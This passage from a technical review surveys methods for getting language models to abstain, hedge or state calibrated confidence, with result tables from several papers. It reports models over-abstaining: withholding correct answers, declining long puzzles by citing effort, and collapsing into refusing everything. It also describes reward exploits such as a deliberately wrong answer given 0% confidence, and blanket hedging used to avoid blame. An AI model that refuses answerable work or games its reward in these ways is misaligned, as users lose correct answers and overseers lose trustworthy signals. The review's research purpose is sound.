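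The six models answered only 8–38% of the questions and abstained on the rest. Llama 3.1 8B, which answered the most, went from about 55 right and 45 wrong answers per 100 questions to about 32 right and 6 wrong.

The method also misses errors that the model makes confidently, and it reinforces them because it keeps confident answers as training targets whether or not they are true. Asaria and colleagues put such errors at 36% of all items. That figure must come from a much looser threshold, since the models gave far fewer wrong answers in the main comparison.

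### Rewarding abstention over error

Reinforcement learning scores the model's current attempts, so it does not depend on labels collected in advance. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. It uses GRPO, an algorithm that has the model answer each question several times and makes responses more likely if they score above the group's average. An abstention scores above average when the other attempts are wrong, so the model learns to abstain in those cases.

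*Honesty over Accuracy* generalises this with Reinforced Hesitation, a training method with an adjustable penalty for errors. The penalty, written λ in the paper, is L in Chow's rule, so a model trained with a penalty of 5 should answer only when it is more than 83% sure. The experiments used a separately trained model for each penalty.

The first tests used logic puzzles in which the solver must work out which of five to seven people are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. When errors carried no penalty, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved about 84% of the puzzles and answered nearly all the rest wrongly. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5%, declined 19.5%, and gave wrong or badly formatted answers to about 3%. It declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 10, more than 99% of the answers it gave were right,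 but it declined a third of the puzzles.

The results on harder material depended on the subject. The mathematics problems came from the hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and the medical questions came from entrance exams.

| Subject and model | Penalty (L) | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Qwen3.5-4B) | 0 | 88% | 0% | 11% | 89% |
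| | 1 | 88% | 6% | 6% | 93% |
| | 10 | 63% | 34% | 3% | 96% |
| Medicine (Qwen3-1.7B) | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| | 1 | 32% | 46% | 22% | 59% |
| | 2 | 16% | 79% | 5% | 75% |
| | 5 | 6% | 93% | 1% | 87% |

In mathematics, a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by less than one percentage point. In medicine, the same penalty reduced errors by 28 percentage points but also reduced right answers by 18. At a penalty of 5, the medical model scored under 2 points per 100 questions under its own scoring rule, barely more than it would have scored by always abstaining. At 10, it declined to answer almost every question. This was sensible because the rule required 91% confidence, and no medical model reached that accuracy even on the questions it answered.

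The mathematics model was much better than the medical model at identifying its likely errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* checked how models trained without a penalty did on the questions that the penalised models declined. Of the mathematics problems declined by the model trained with a penalty of 1, the unpenalised model solved only 34%, compared with 88% of all the mathematics problems. In medicine, the figures were 38% and 50%. Perhaps working through a problem gives a model more evidence about whether it will succeed than trying to recall a medical fact does.

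Higher penalties for wrong answers make models withhold many more correct ones. The unpenalised model solved 75% of the mathematics problems that the model with a penalty of 10 declined. At that penalty, declining them still earned more points than answering would have, but a user who could easily check the answers would have preferred to see them.

Some models also seem to have learned to give up when the work gets long. In a sample of 44 abstentions on the logic puzzles, 59% cited time or effort, and only 14% described reasoning that had reached an impasse. One model solved a certain puzzle every time without a penalty, but the version with a penalty of 10 declined it in 72% of attempts. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its decision, but these cases suggest that models may use length in place of a proper estimate of their chance of success.

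### Passing on declined questions

When a model abstains, the question can also be passed to another model. *Honesty over Accuracy* arranges its models in a cascade. The most cautious model receives the question first. If it abstains, the question goes to the next most cautious, and so on down to the model trained without a penalty.

In mathematics, the five-model cascade got 90% of questions right with an average of 1.6 queries per question. A majority vote of 16 answers from the unpenalised model got 91% right but used ten times as many queries. The last model in the cascade almost never abstains, so the cascade's error rate rose back to 10%, close to that model's 11% on its own. Without that model, the cascade got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the model trained with a penalty of 1 achieved alone (87.6% right and 6.3% wrong). The cascade is therefore an efficient way to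 recover coverage, but it loses most of the reduction in errors if the final model always answers. The paper also suggests ending the cascade with a human expert, which would avoid this.

A developer can also ask the same model again, since its reasoning varies between attempts. With up to 64 attempts per puzzle, the logic model with a penalty of 1 increased its correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, while its wrong or badly formatted answers rose from about 3% to 7%. The gains in mathematics were smaller, and retrying should help least with facts that the model never learned.

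### Too little and too much abstention

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on medical multiple-choice questions with an added "I don't know" option. They kept the penalty for an error at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, r. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, a model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

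| Model | Reward for abstaining (r) | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | −0.25 | 38% | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| | 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen | −0.25 | 38% | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| | 0 | 50% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 48% | 10% | 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Granite's rise in abstention from 7% to 100% is far too large to be explained by chance.

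The opposite problem appeared on open-ended mathematics, where the model has to write its own answer. Reinforcement learning raised Granite's accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never abstained. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of problems. With eight attempts at each problem, about one group of attempts in 400 would include an abstention, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce.

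Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first fine-tuning Granite on data with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They point out that this halved the original model's errors. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, however, it got 31 points fewer right and only 8 points fewer wrong. R-Tuning-style labels did even worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the share of "I don't know" responses after fine-tuning, about 60%, which reinforcement learning could not undo. The failure is not inevitable, since Reinforced Hesitation did get a larger model to abstain selectively on mathematics.

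### Collapse into constant abstention

A model can stop answering even when it knows the answers. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how this happens when abstaining is a separate action, answering every question loses points on average, and the questions share parameters, so that learning to decline one makes the model more likely to decline others. Early in training, the model can then raise its score fastest by answering all questions less often.

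Jha and colleagues' results fit this account. Granite's original accuracy was 47%, below the thresholds of 50% and 65% at which it mostly or entirely stopped answering. Qwen's was 67%, just above its highest threshold, and it kept answering more than half of the questions.

Once a model has nearly stopped answering, it gets very little signal to start again. If p is its probability of attempting an answer, the effect of the reward on that choice is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on the choice to answer shrinks by the same factor, so it fails when the developer needs it. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a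 training chart.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on a mixture of easy and hard questions, penalties on the hard ones stopped it from answering easy ones it could get right. On 500 easy questions that were not in the training data, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. It kept answering the easy questions when the rewards and penalties were removed for the hard ones only.

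Models sometimes recover from collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, stayed silent for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, though Che and colleagues ran this test only once. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the logic model with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining everything. Che and colleagues chose a training mixture on which always answering would lose points, and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token. Their experiments show that the mechanism is real, but not how often it would occur in ordinary training.

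GRPO can introduce a further error because it divides each response's distance from the group's average score by the group's standard deviation. If a model abstains in seven of eight attempts and answers wrongly in the other, the wrong answer gets an adjusted score of −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A right answer in its place would get +2.6. The model therefore learns as if the penalty were always 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50% even if the developer wanted 90%. Reinforced Hesitation uses a version of GRPO without this division.

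Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found a related "abstention trap" in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Early in training, most groups of attempts that included abstentions otherwise contained only wrong answers, so abstaining nearly always looked like the better choice. To fix this, KARL uses each group to estimate what the model currently knows. If at least one attempt is right, it penalises both errors and abstentions. If none is right, it rewards abstaining. Because the estimate changes as the model learns, KARL avoids relying on outdated labels.

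On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 43% right and 17% wrong with KARL, against 35% and 12% with TruthRL's reward. Gao and colleagues call this a better trade-off, but KARL gives about 8 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so it scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about 1.5 times the credit for a right answer. KARL's test of knowledge is also lenient, because one right answer in eight attempts is enough to pass. A model with a one in ten chance of answering a question correctly will pass 57% of the time, and KARL will then penalise it for abstaining.

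Che and colleagues would instead have the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, leaving the decision to abstain until later.

### What training adds

A trained model may make fewer errors because it has become better at choosing when to abstain or because it has become better at answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two effects by comparing TruthRL with a filter that withholds the original model's least certain answers. The filter samples several answers to each question and measures how much they differ in meaning. The comparison used three models and three sets of factual questions.

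At the same coverage, the original model had got wrong 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those that the filter declined, so learning to abstain did not make TruthRL any better than the filter at choosing which questions to decline. TruthRL still made fewer errors, but only because its training had also improved the model's answers.

TruthRL's coverage was also hard to adjust. Changing the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, whereas Jha and colleagues' two models responded strongly to smaller changes. Part of the reason may be that GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within each group. In a group with only errors and abstentions, the adjusted scores are the same for any abstention reward higher than the score for an error. The exact reward matters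 only in groups that also contain a right answer, which are presumably more common on multiple-choice tests, where guesses often succeed.

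## The case for flagging doubt instead of withholding answers

Training a model to abstain reduces errors but also makes it withhold some correct answers. Yona and colleagues argue that better training will do little to reduce this loss, because models distinguish imperfectly between their correct and incorrect answers. They propose that a model should also give doubtful answers, worded to show how doubtful they are.

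Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. They conjecture that recognising these gaps is inherently difficult. Part of their evidence comes from an attempt to train models to report their own failures. The models learned to report deliberate rule-breaking but not hallucinations, which Yona and colleagues attribute to models being unable to report errors they do not represent internally. Their argument covers short factual questions with clear answers, put to models without search or other tools.

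### What silence costs

Yona and colleagues illustrate the loss of right answers with a simulated model that answers 25,000 questions and gets 25% wrong. They chose its confidence scores to resemble published measurements of real models. The scores are almost perfectly calibrated, but right and wrong answers often have similar scores, so the AUROC is only 0.71. To cut wrong answers from 25% of the questions to 5%, this model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. They also estimate the loss for models whose scores better separate right answers from wrong ones, and their figures work out as follows per 100 questions.

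| Policy | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Cut errors to 5, AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| Cut errors to 5, AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| Cut errors to 5, AUROC 0.95 | over 71 | 5 | under 24 |

At an AUROC of 0.71, the model withholds 39 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. Yona and colleagues call the loss of right answers a "utility tax" and say that no published method for knowledge questions comes close to an AUROC of 0.95.

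The 52% figure is near the worst case, because the target is strict and 0.71 is near the bottom of the 0.70 to 0.85 range that Yona and colleagues report for real models. With the score distributions they used, halving the errors would mean withholding only about 20% of the right answers, or 15 right answers along with 12 or 13 wrong ones. The argument is therefore strongest against trying to eliminate hallucinations, and weaker against moderate abstention. It would also be weaker if someone found a better signal. Some researchers think that models represent truth internally and that better probes could detect it, but Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for rare facts.

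The loss arises because a confidence cut-off cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when the model is equally confident in both. If the model hedges these answers instead of withholding them, the reader still gets the right ones, though every hedged answer carries a warning. Yona and colleagues compare this to a good doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing firm diagnoses from hypotheses rather than for knowing everything.

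### Matching the words to the confidence

Yona and colleagues call their aim faithful uncertainty, meaning that the doubt a model expresses should match its internal uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced the idea and proposed a way to measure it. A tester asks the model the same question many times, and the model's confidence in a claim is the share of its answers that do not contradict the claim. The claim's decisiveness is the probability a reader would give it based on the wording alone, which in practice another language model estimates. The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and decisiveness across its claims.

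Suppose a model's repeated answers support the five claims about Elin Strand at the rates given earlier: 98%, 92%, 85%, 55% and 30%. If it asserts all five flatly, each has a decisiveness of 100%. The gaps between decisiveness and support are 2, 8, 15, 45 and 70 points, which average 28, so faithfulness is 0.72. If the model writes "I think" before the date of the book, and a reader takes that to mean 60%, the gap for that claim shrinks to 5 points. If a hedge on the year of death conveys 30%, that gap disappears. With both hedges, faithfulness rises to 0.94.

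A model that is nearly always confident could get a high average without ever hedging. Researchers therefore sort responses by confidence, usually into ten bands, and give each band equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5, and most models score about that without special prompting or training. A model that made every claim sound like an even chance would score 0.75, because its confidence would differ from 50% by an average of 25 points. The formula therefore does not give 0.5 for every wording unrelated to confidence, although the literature often says it does, and a score below 0.75 does not show that a model hedges selectively.

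Yona and colleagues consider faithful uncertainty more achievable than eliminating errors. A model needs access to the truth to avoid every error, but to be faithful it only has to detect its own confidence and express it.

This also means that a model can meet the aim and still be wrong. If it answers "1902" every time, it should state without hedging that Elin Strand died in 1902, even if she did not. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" but still count them as hallucinations, and think that only more knowledge will remove them. Flags also catch no more errors than abstention based on the same confidence signal, and they leave the reader to work out which of the flagged answers are right. The trade-off therefore passes from the model to the reader, who may know more about the stakes and can sometimes check the answer. This description is more accurate than Yona and colleagues'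 claim that the trade-off "dissolves" once models express uncertainty.

They also list obstacles to training. Fixed training examples go out of date, as they do with R-Tuning. Post-training tends to make models more overconfident than their base versions. A model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions someone obscure, and so appear faithful without using its own confidence. A single level of confidence also does not show why the model is unsure. The model should say "it depends what you mean" when a question is ambiguous and "I don't recall" when it lacks a fact.

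### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, developed a fine-tuning method for this purpose, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). It needs a list of questions but no correct answers. One of their test questions asks who directed *Anything Else*, a film by Woody Allen. Suppose that a model answers it ten times, naming Allen nine times and somebody else once. FUT would handle one of the nine answers like this:

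1. **Draw an answer.** The model writes, "The director of *Anything Else* was Woody Allen."
2. **Split it into assertions.** This answer has only one. Eikema and colleagues skipped the step in their experiments, because at least 98% of the answers made a single claim.
3. **Estimate the confidence in each assertion.** A small language model compares the assertion with the other nine answers. Eight of them agree, so the confidence is 8/9, or 89%.
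4. **Convert the number to a hedge.** The table below gives "very likely" for 89%. Another language model works this into the sentence: "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*."
5. **Fine-tune the model on the result.** The training data include hedged versions of all ten answers, so that the model learns to hedge without changing how often it gives each answer.

| Confidence | Hedge |
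|---|---|
| 0–10% | Impossible |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible |
| 20–30% | Unlikely |
| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful |
| 40–55% | Possible |
| 55–70% | Likely |
| 70–80% | Quite likely |
| 80–90% | Very likely |
| 90–100% | Certain |

The hedges are based on research into how people interpret such words. None of the other answers supports the one that names a different director, so its hedged version states that it is "impossible" that this person directed the film.

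Eikema and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure people and works. Training raised the faithfulness of the largest model, OLMo 2 13B, from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the original model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions and how the hedge was attached.

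Using the same hedge for every answer could score nearly 0.78, but the paper's examples suggest that the model learned to hedge selectively. It labelled Woody Allen "very likely" as the director of *Anything Else*, but labelled its best guess for *Two of Us* "unlikely", where its answers varied widely. The exact phrases mattered little, since a different set of nine hedges gave a faithfulness of 0.80. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that FUT does not prevent a model from being confidently wrong.

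### Rewarding accurate percentages

A model can also state its confidence as a number, and developers can then reward it for getting the number right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, answers it, reasons about how sure it is, and gives a percentage. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

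reward = y − (q − y)².

The squared gap is the Brier score, which meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
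| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The honest figure earns the most. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²,

which is highest when q equals p. An honest model then earns p², so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier score alone, the best strategy would be to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence in it, which leaves no gap. An honest 60% would lose 0.24 on average. The choice of calibration measure also matters. If developers kept the reward for correctness but replaced the squared gap with the logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, whose penalty has no limit, the honest 60% answer would score about −0.07 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would still score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their approach works with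 the Brier score and with other scores whose penalty has a limit, if the reward for correctness is large enough.

RLCR is closely related to training a model to abstain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) supposes that a separate program shows the model's answer only if the stated confidence reaches a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention earns nothing, which is the scoring in Chow's rule on a different scale. The average of this score over all thresholds from 0 to 100% is exactly half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains one model for all error penalties at once, instead of a separate model for each as Reinforced Hesitation did.

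Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They ran a separate experiment on mathematics. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

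| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, after training on HotpotQA | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, after training on mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

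RLCR made the percentages far more accurate with almost no loss of right answers. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinarily trained model to reason in the same way, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this reasoning, its error was only 0.09.

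In the MIT EECS article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026), Isha Puri said that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The results support this for unfamiliar tasks. Training on HotpotQA for correctness alone raised the calibration error on the six other datasets from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA itself, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, presumably because the model was still overconfident but right more often.

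The gains in discrimination are more modest. An AUROC of 0.69 is much better than chance but slightly below the 0.71 in Yona and colleagues' simulation. Hiding the low-confidence answers would therefore still hide many right ones. On the six other datasets, the stated confidence was off by 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

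*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out another limit of this kind of training, which is that it learns only from the confidence values in the model's own attempts. If every attempt gives 95%, the training provides no evidence that 60% would have received a higher reward. Granite's training on mathematics had the same problem, because the model almost never abstained during training.

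### Prompts, self-assessment and rewriting

Developers can also improve flags without any training. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a language model write instructions that describe the chatbot as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. These instructions improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request for hedging in 83% of comparisons. Much of the gain came from the examples of hedges. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, about 0.69 with instructions that gave only the examples, and 0.75 with the full version. A blanket hedge would also score 0.75, so we cannot tell from these averages alone how much of the gain came from hedging in the right places.

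In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a faithful confidence score to each sentence. During training, the model also predicts how faithful its scores are, and its more faithful responses count for more if that prediction is accurate. Another model can then turn the scores into hedges that suit the reader. The table shows average results on ten datasets, using a revised measure of faithfulness.

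| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without self-assessment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

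Even with MetaFaith's instructions, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. Small models can therefore learn to describe their own uncertainty better than much more capable ones do. FUT did worse here than in Eikema and colleagues' own tests, and it lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 17 points. These datasets include mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the short factual questions that FUT trains on. The developers of the winning method ran this comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

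Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use software to rewrite a finished answer with suitable hedges. The software estimates the confidence behind the answer, corrects the estimate using questions with known answers, and looks up hedges that convey about that much confidence. A language model then works them into the text. This reduced calibration error by up to 58%. They also report an improvement of up to 66% in "faithfulness", by which they mean how little the truth would surprise a reader, not how well the text matches the model's internal confidence.

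The difference matters when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. FUT teaches the model to call that answer "certain", while the correction of Yeh and colleagues would weaken the wording if the model had often been wrong when it was equally confident. However, the correction needs correct answers to learn from, and it also weakens the wording of right answers given with the same confidence. The two aims can also conflict. When Liu, Yona and colleagues added two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy, faithfulness scores fell from between 0.5 and 0.6 to below 0.3.

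### The reply in favour of silence

When a model flags a false answer as doubtful, readers can still repeat the answer without the flag. Someone who copies Elin Strand's year of death into a family tree can easily leave out "she may have", but would have no year to copy if the model had withheld it.

Flags are also of little use when confidence is very low. After training with FUT, OLMo 2 13B described 54% of its answers on PopQA as "impossible" or "almost impossible". A user who asks who directed a film learns next to nothing from reading that it is almost impossible that a certain person did. "I don't know" would be shorter and clearer. The small loss of accuracy under FUT doesn't reflect this problem, because Eikema and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the correct name, however it was hedged. A developer could avoid the problem by having the model abstain below some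 level of confidence and hedge above it, but would then have to choose that level.

Another objection is that hedging everything is an easy way to avoid blame. If only confident errors count as hallucinations, a company could report none by adding "I may be wrong" to every answer. Yona and colleagues agree that uniform hedging gives the reader no signal, so they ask for faithful hedges, not just more of them. But their definition of hallucination does not rule out uniform hedging, and neither does the usual faithfulness score, which gives it 0.75.

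RLCR's reward does better because it scores a blanket hedge above false certainty but below a hedge that distinguishes between answers. The model from earlier, which gets 60 of 100 questions right, earns an average of 0.20 per question if it claims to be certain every time and 0.36 if it says 60% every time. It earns 0.44 if it says 83% for the 60 answers of which 50 are right and 25% for the 40 of which 10 are right. A company that reports a low hallucination rate under the narrower definition should also publish a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, next to it.

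Yona and colleagues also consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that a model can flag only the uncertain part, such as one date or one line of code, and state the rest plainly. Giving confidence as a percentage is even more flexible, because software can use it to decide which answers each user sees. It could show every answer to a researcher who will check them, but hide those below 90% from a patient who will not.

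## The case for deciding outside the model

In what researchers call selective answering, the model always gives its best answer, and separate software decides whether the user sees it. The software can compute its own score for each answer, instead of relying on the confidence the model states, and withhold answers that score below a threshold.

The strongest argument for deciding outside the model is that the operator can set a different threshold for each application and change it without retraining anything. Training gives much coarser control. In further tests of TruthRL, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question when abstaining scored the same as an error (−1). It answered far fewer when the reward for abstaining rose to −0.9, and higher rewards made little further difference. An operator can add a filter to a model trained to abstain, but the filter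 can only withhold more answers and can't recover those the model never wrote.

Putting the threshold in the prompt is not a dependable substitute, since the models that Kalai and colleagues tested still guessed too often when the question stated the penalty. (Moon compares models' own decisions with an external threshold.)

An external rule is also easier to audit. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026), which studies a small yes-or-no classifier, not a chatbot, argues that people should be able to inspect the policy for withholding decisions. A chatbot's operator can log every score, threshold and withheld answer. Because the model still produces an answer before the rule withholds it, a tester can also count how many withheld answers were right, which measures over-abstention directly.

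### Signals and their costs

How well the rule works depends on its score. The score that takes the least compute is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, which it calculates anyway. But this mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording, because the probability is split between equivalent answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The score also tends to fall as answers get longer.

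Another option is to measure agreement among repeated answers. The two-answer mitigation that Kalai and colleagues tested is the smallest version of this, and semantic entropy, explained below, is a more refined one. A third option is to show the model its answer in a second query and ask whether it is true. The score is then the probability of "True" as the next word, relative to "False".

Zhang and colleagues compared three of these signals in the same tests they used for TruthRL. With each signal, they withheld as many answers as TruthRL declined.

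| Signal | Extra work per question | Withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 59% |
| Second query | One short query | 75% |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers, and comparisons of their meanings | 85% |

Their figures imply that withholding answers at random would have given about 55%, so token probabilities were barely better than chance. This may be because the models reasoned before answering. Once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, it gives the words of that answer a probability close to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

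A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. It adds little computation per question, much less than repeated sampling, but the operator needs access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) removes the need for marked answers by training the probe to predict semantic entropy instead.

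### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to a question and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p,

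where the sum runs over all the groups. (The full version weights each answer by its probability. This simpler version, which only counts answers, performs about as well.)

Suppose a model answers the question "When did Elin Strand's first book come out?" five times.

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | "1874", "In 1874", "It came out in 1874" | 0.6 | 0.31 |
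| 1876 | "1876" | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1881 | "Her first book appeared in 1881" | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The total is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing and 1.61 if they all had different meanings. A method that compared only the wording would treat these as five different answers and give 1.61.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the full version on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. Its average AUROC was 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.70 for a second query. The models, such as Llama 2, are now old. An AUROC of 0.79 is also no better than usual for factual questions, so a filter based on the method will still withhold many right answers.

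The grouping can go wrong. Llama 2 sometimes dated the launch of a television service to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", and the method counted these as two meanings and treated a correct answer as doubtful. Semantic entropy also describes the whole set of answers rather than the one the user would see. In the example, the score is 0.95 whether the system shows 1874 or 1881. Counting how many samples agree with the chosen answer avoids this problem.

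Measuring agreement among a model's answers cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that such errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger. Four representative types of detector, including some that do not rely on agreement, had trouble detecting them.

### Conformal abstention

A score still needs a threshold. Conformal abstention chooses one from labelled examples and comes with a mathematical guarantee, even if the score is badly calibrated. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply it as follows:

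1. The operator chooses the largest acceptable error rate, α, and collects n questions with known answers. These are the calibration set.
2. The model answers each question. Software scores the answer, for example by how many of ten further samples agree with it, and marks it right or wrong.
3. For each possible threshold, the software counts the errors that the system would have shown, meaning wrong answers with a score at or above the threshold.
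4. It picks the lowest threshold at which (errors shown + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α.
5. In use, the system shows an answer only if its score reaches that threshold.

With 999 calibration questions and an α of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 errors. The extra 1 in the formula counts the new question as an error too, which makes at most 50 errors in 1,000 questions. If the new question is no different from the others, it is no more likely than they are to be one of the 50, so its chance of producing a visible error is at most 5%.

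The exact guarantee is that

P(the system shows an answer and the answer is wrong) ≤ α,

where the probability covers both the draw of the calibration set and the draw of the new question. It holds if the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent random draws from the same stream of questions meet this condition. If users start asking harder questions, or questions on other subjects, the guarantee no longer applies.

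Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Gemini Pro, a 2023 model, with puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. They set α at 10% and used 3,200 calibration questions. With agreement as the score, the system abstained on 11–12% of the puzzles and gave wrong answers to 7–8%. With token probabilities, it had to abstain on 22% to keep wrong answers at 8%. The two scores did about equally well on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

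The guarantee limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer, so it is weaker than it may sound. A system that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong meets a 5% limit, though half the answers users see are false. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead limits the error rate among the answers shown. Its method estimates this rate on the calibration set, adds a margin for sampling error and picks the threshold that allows the most answers while meeting the target. The limit holds with a high probability that the operator chooses, again provided that new questions resemble those in the calibration set.

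This stronger promise can require a lot of silence. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a model gets a share μ of all questions wrong, and the target for the answers shown is a lower rate α, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

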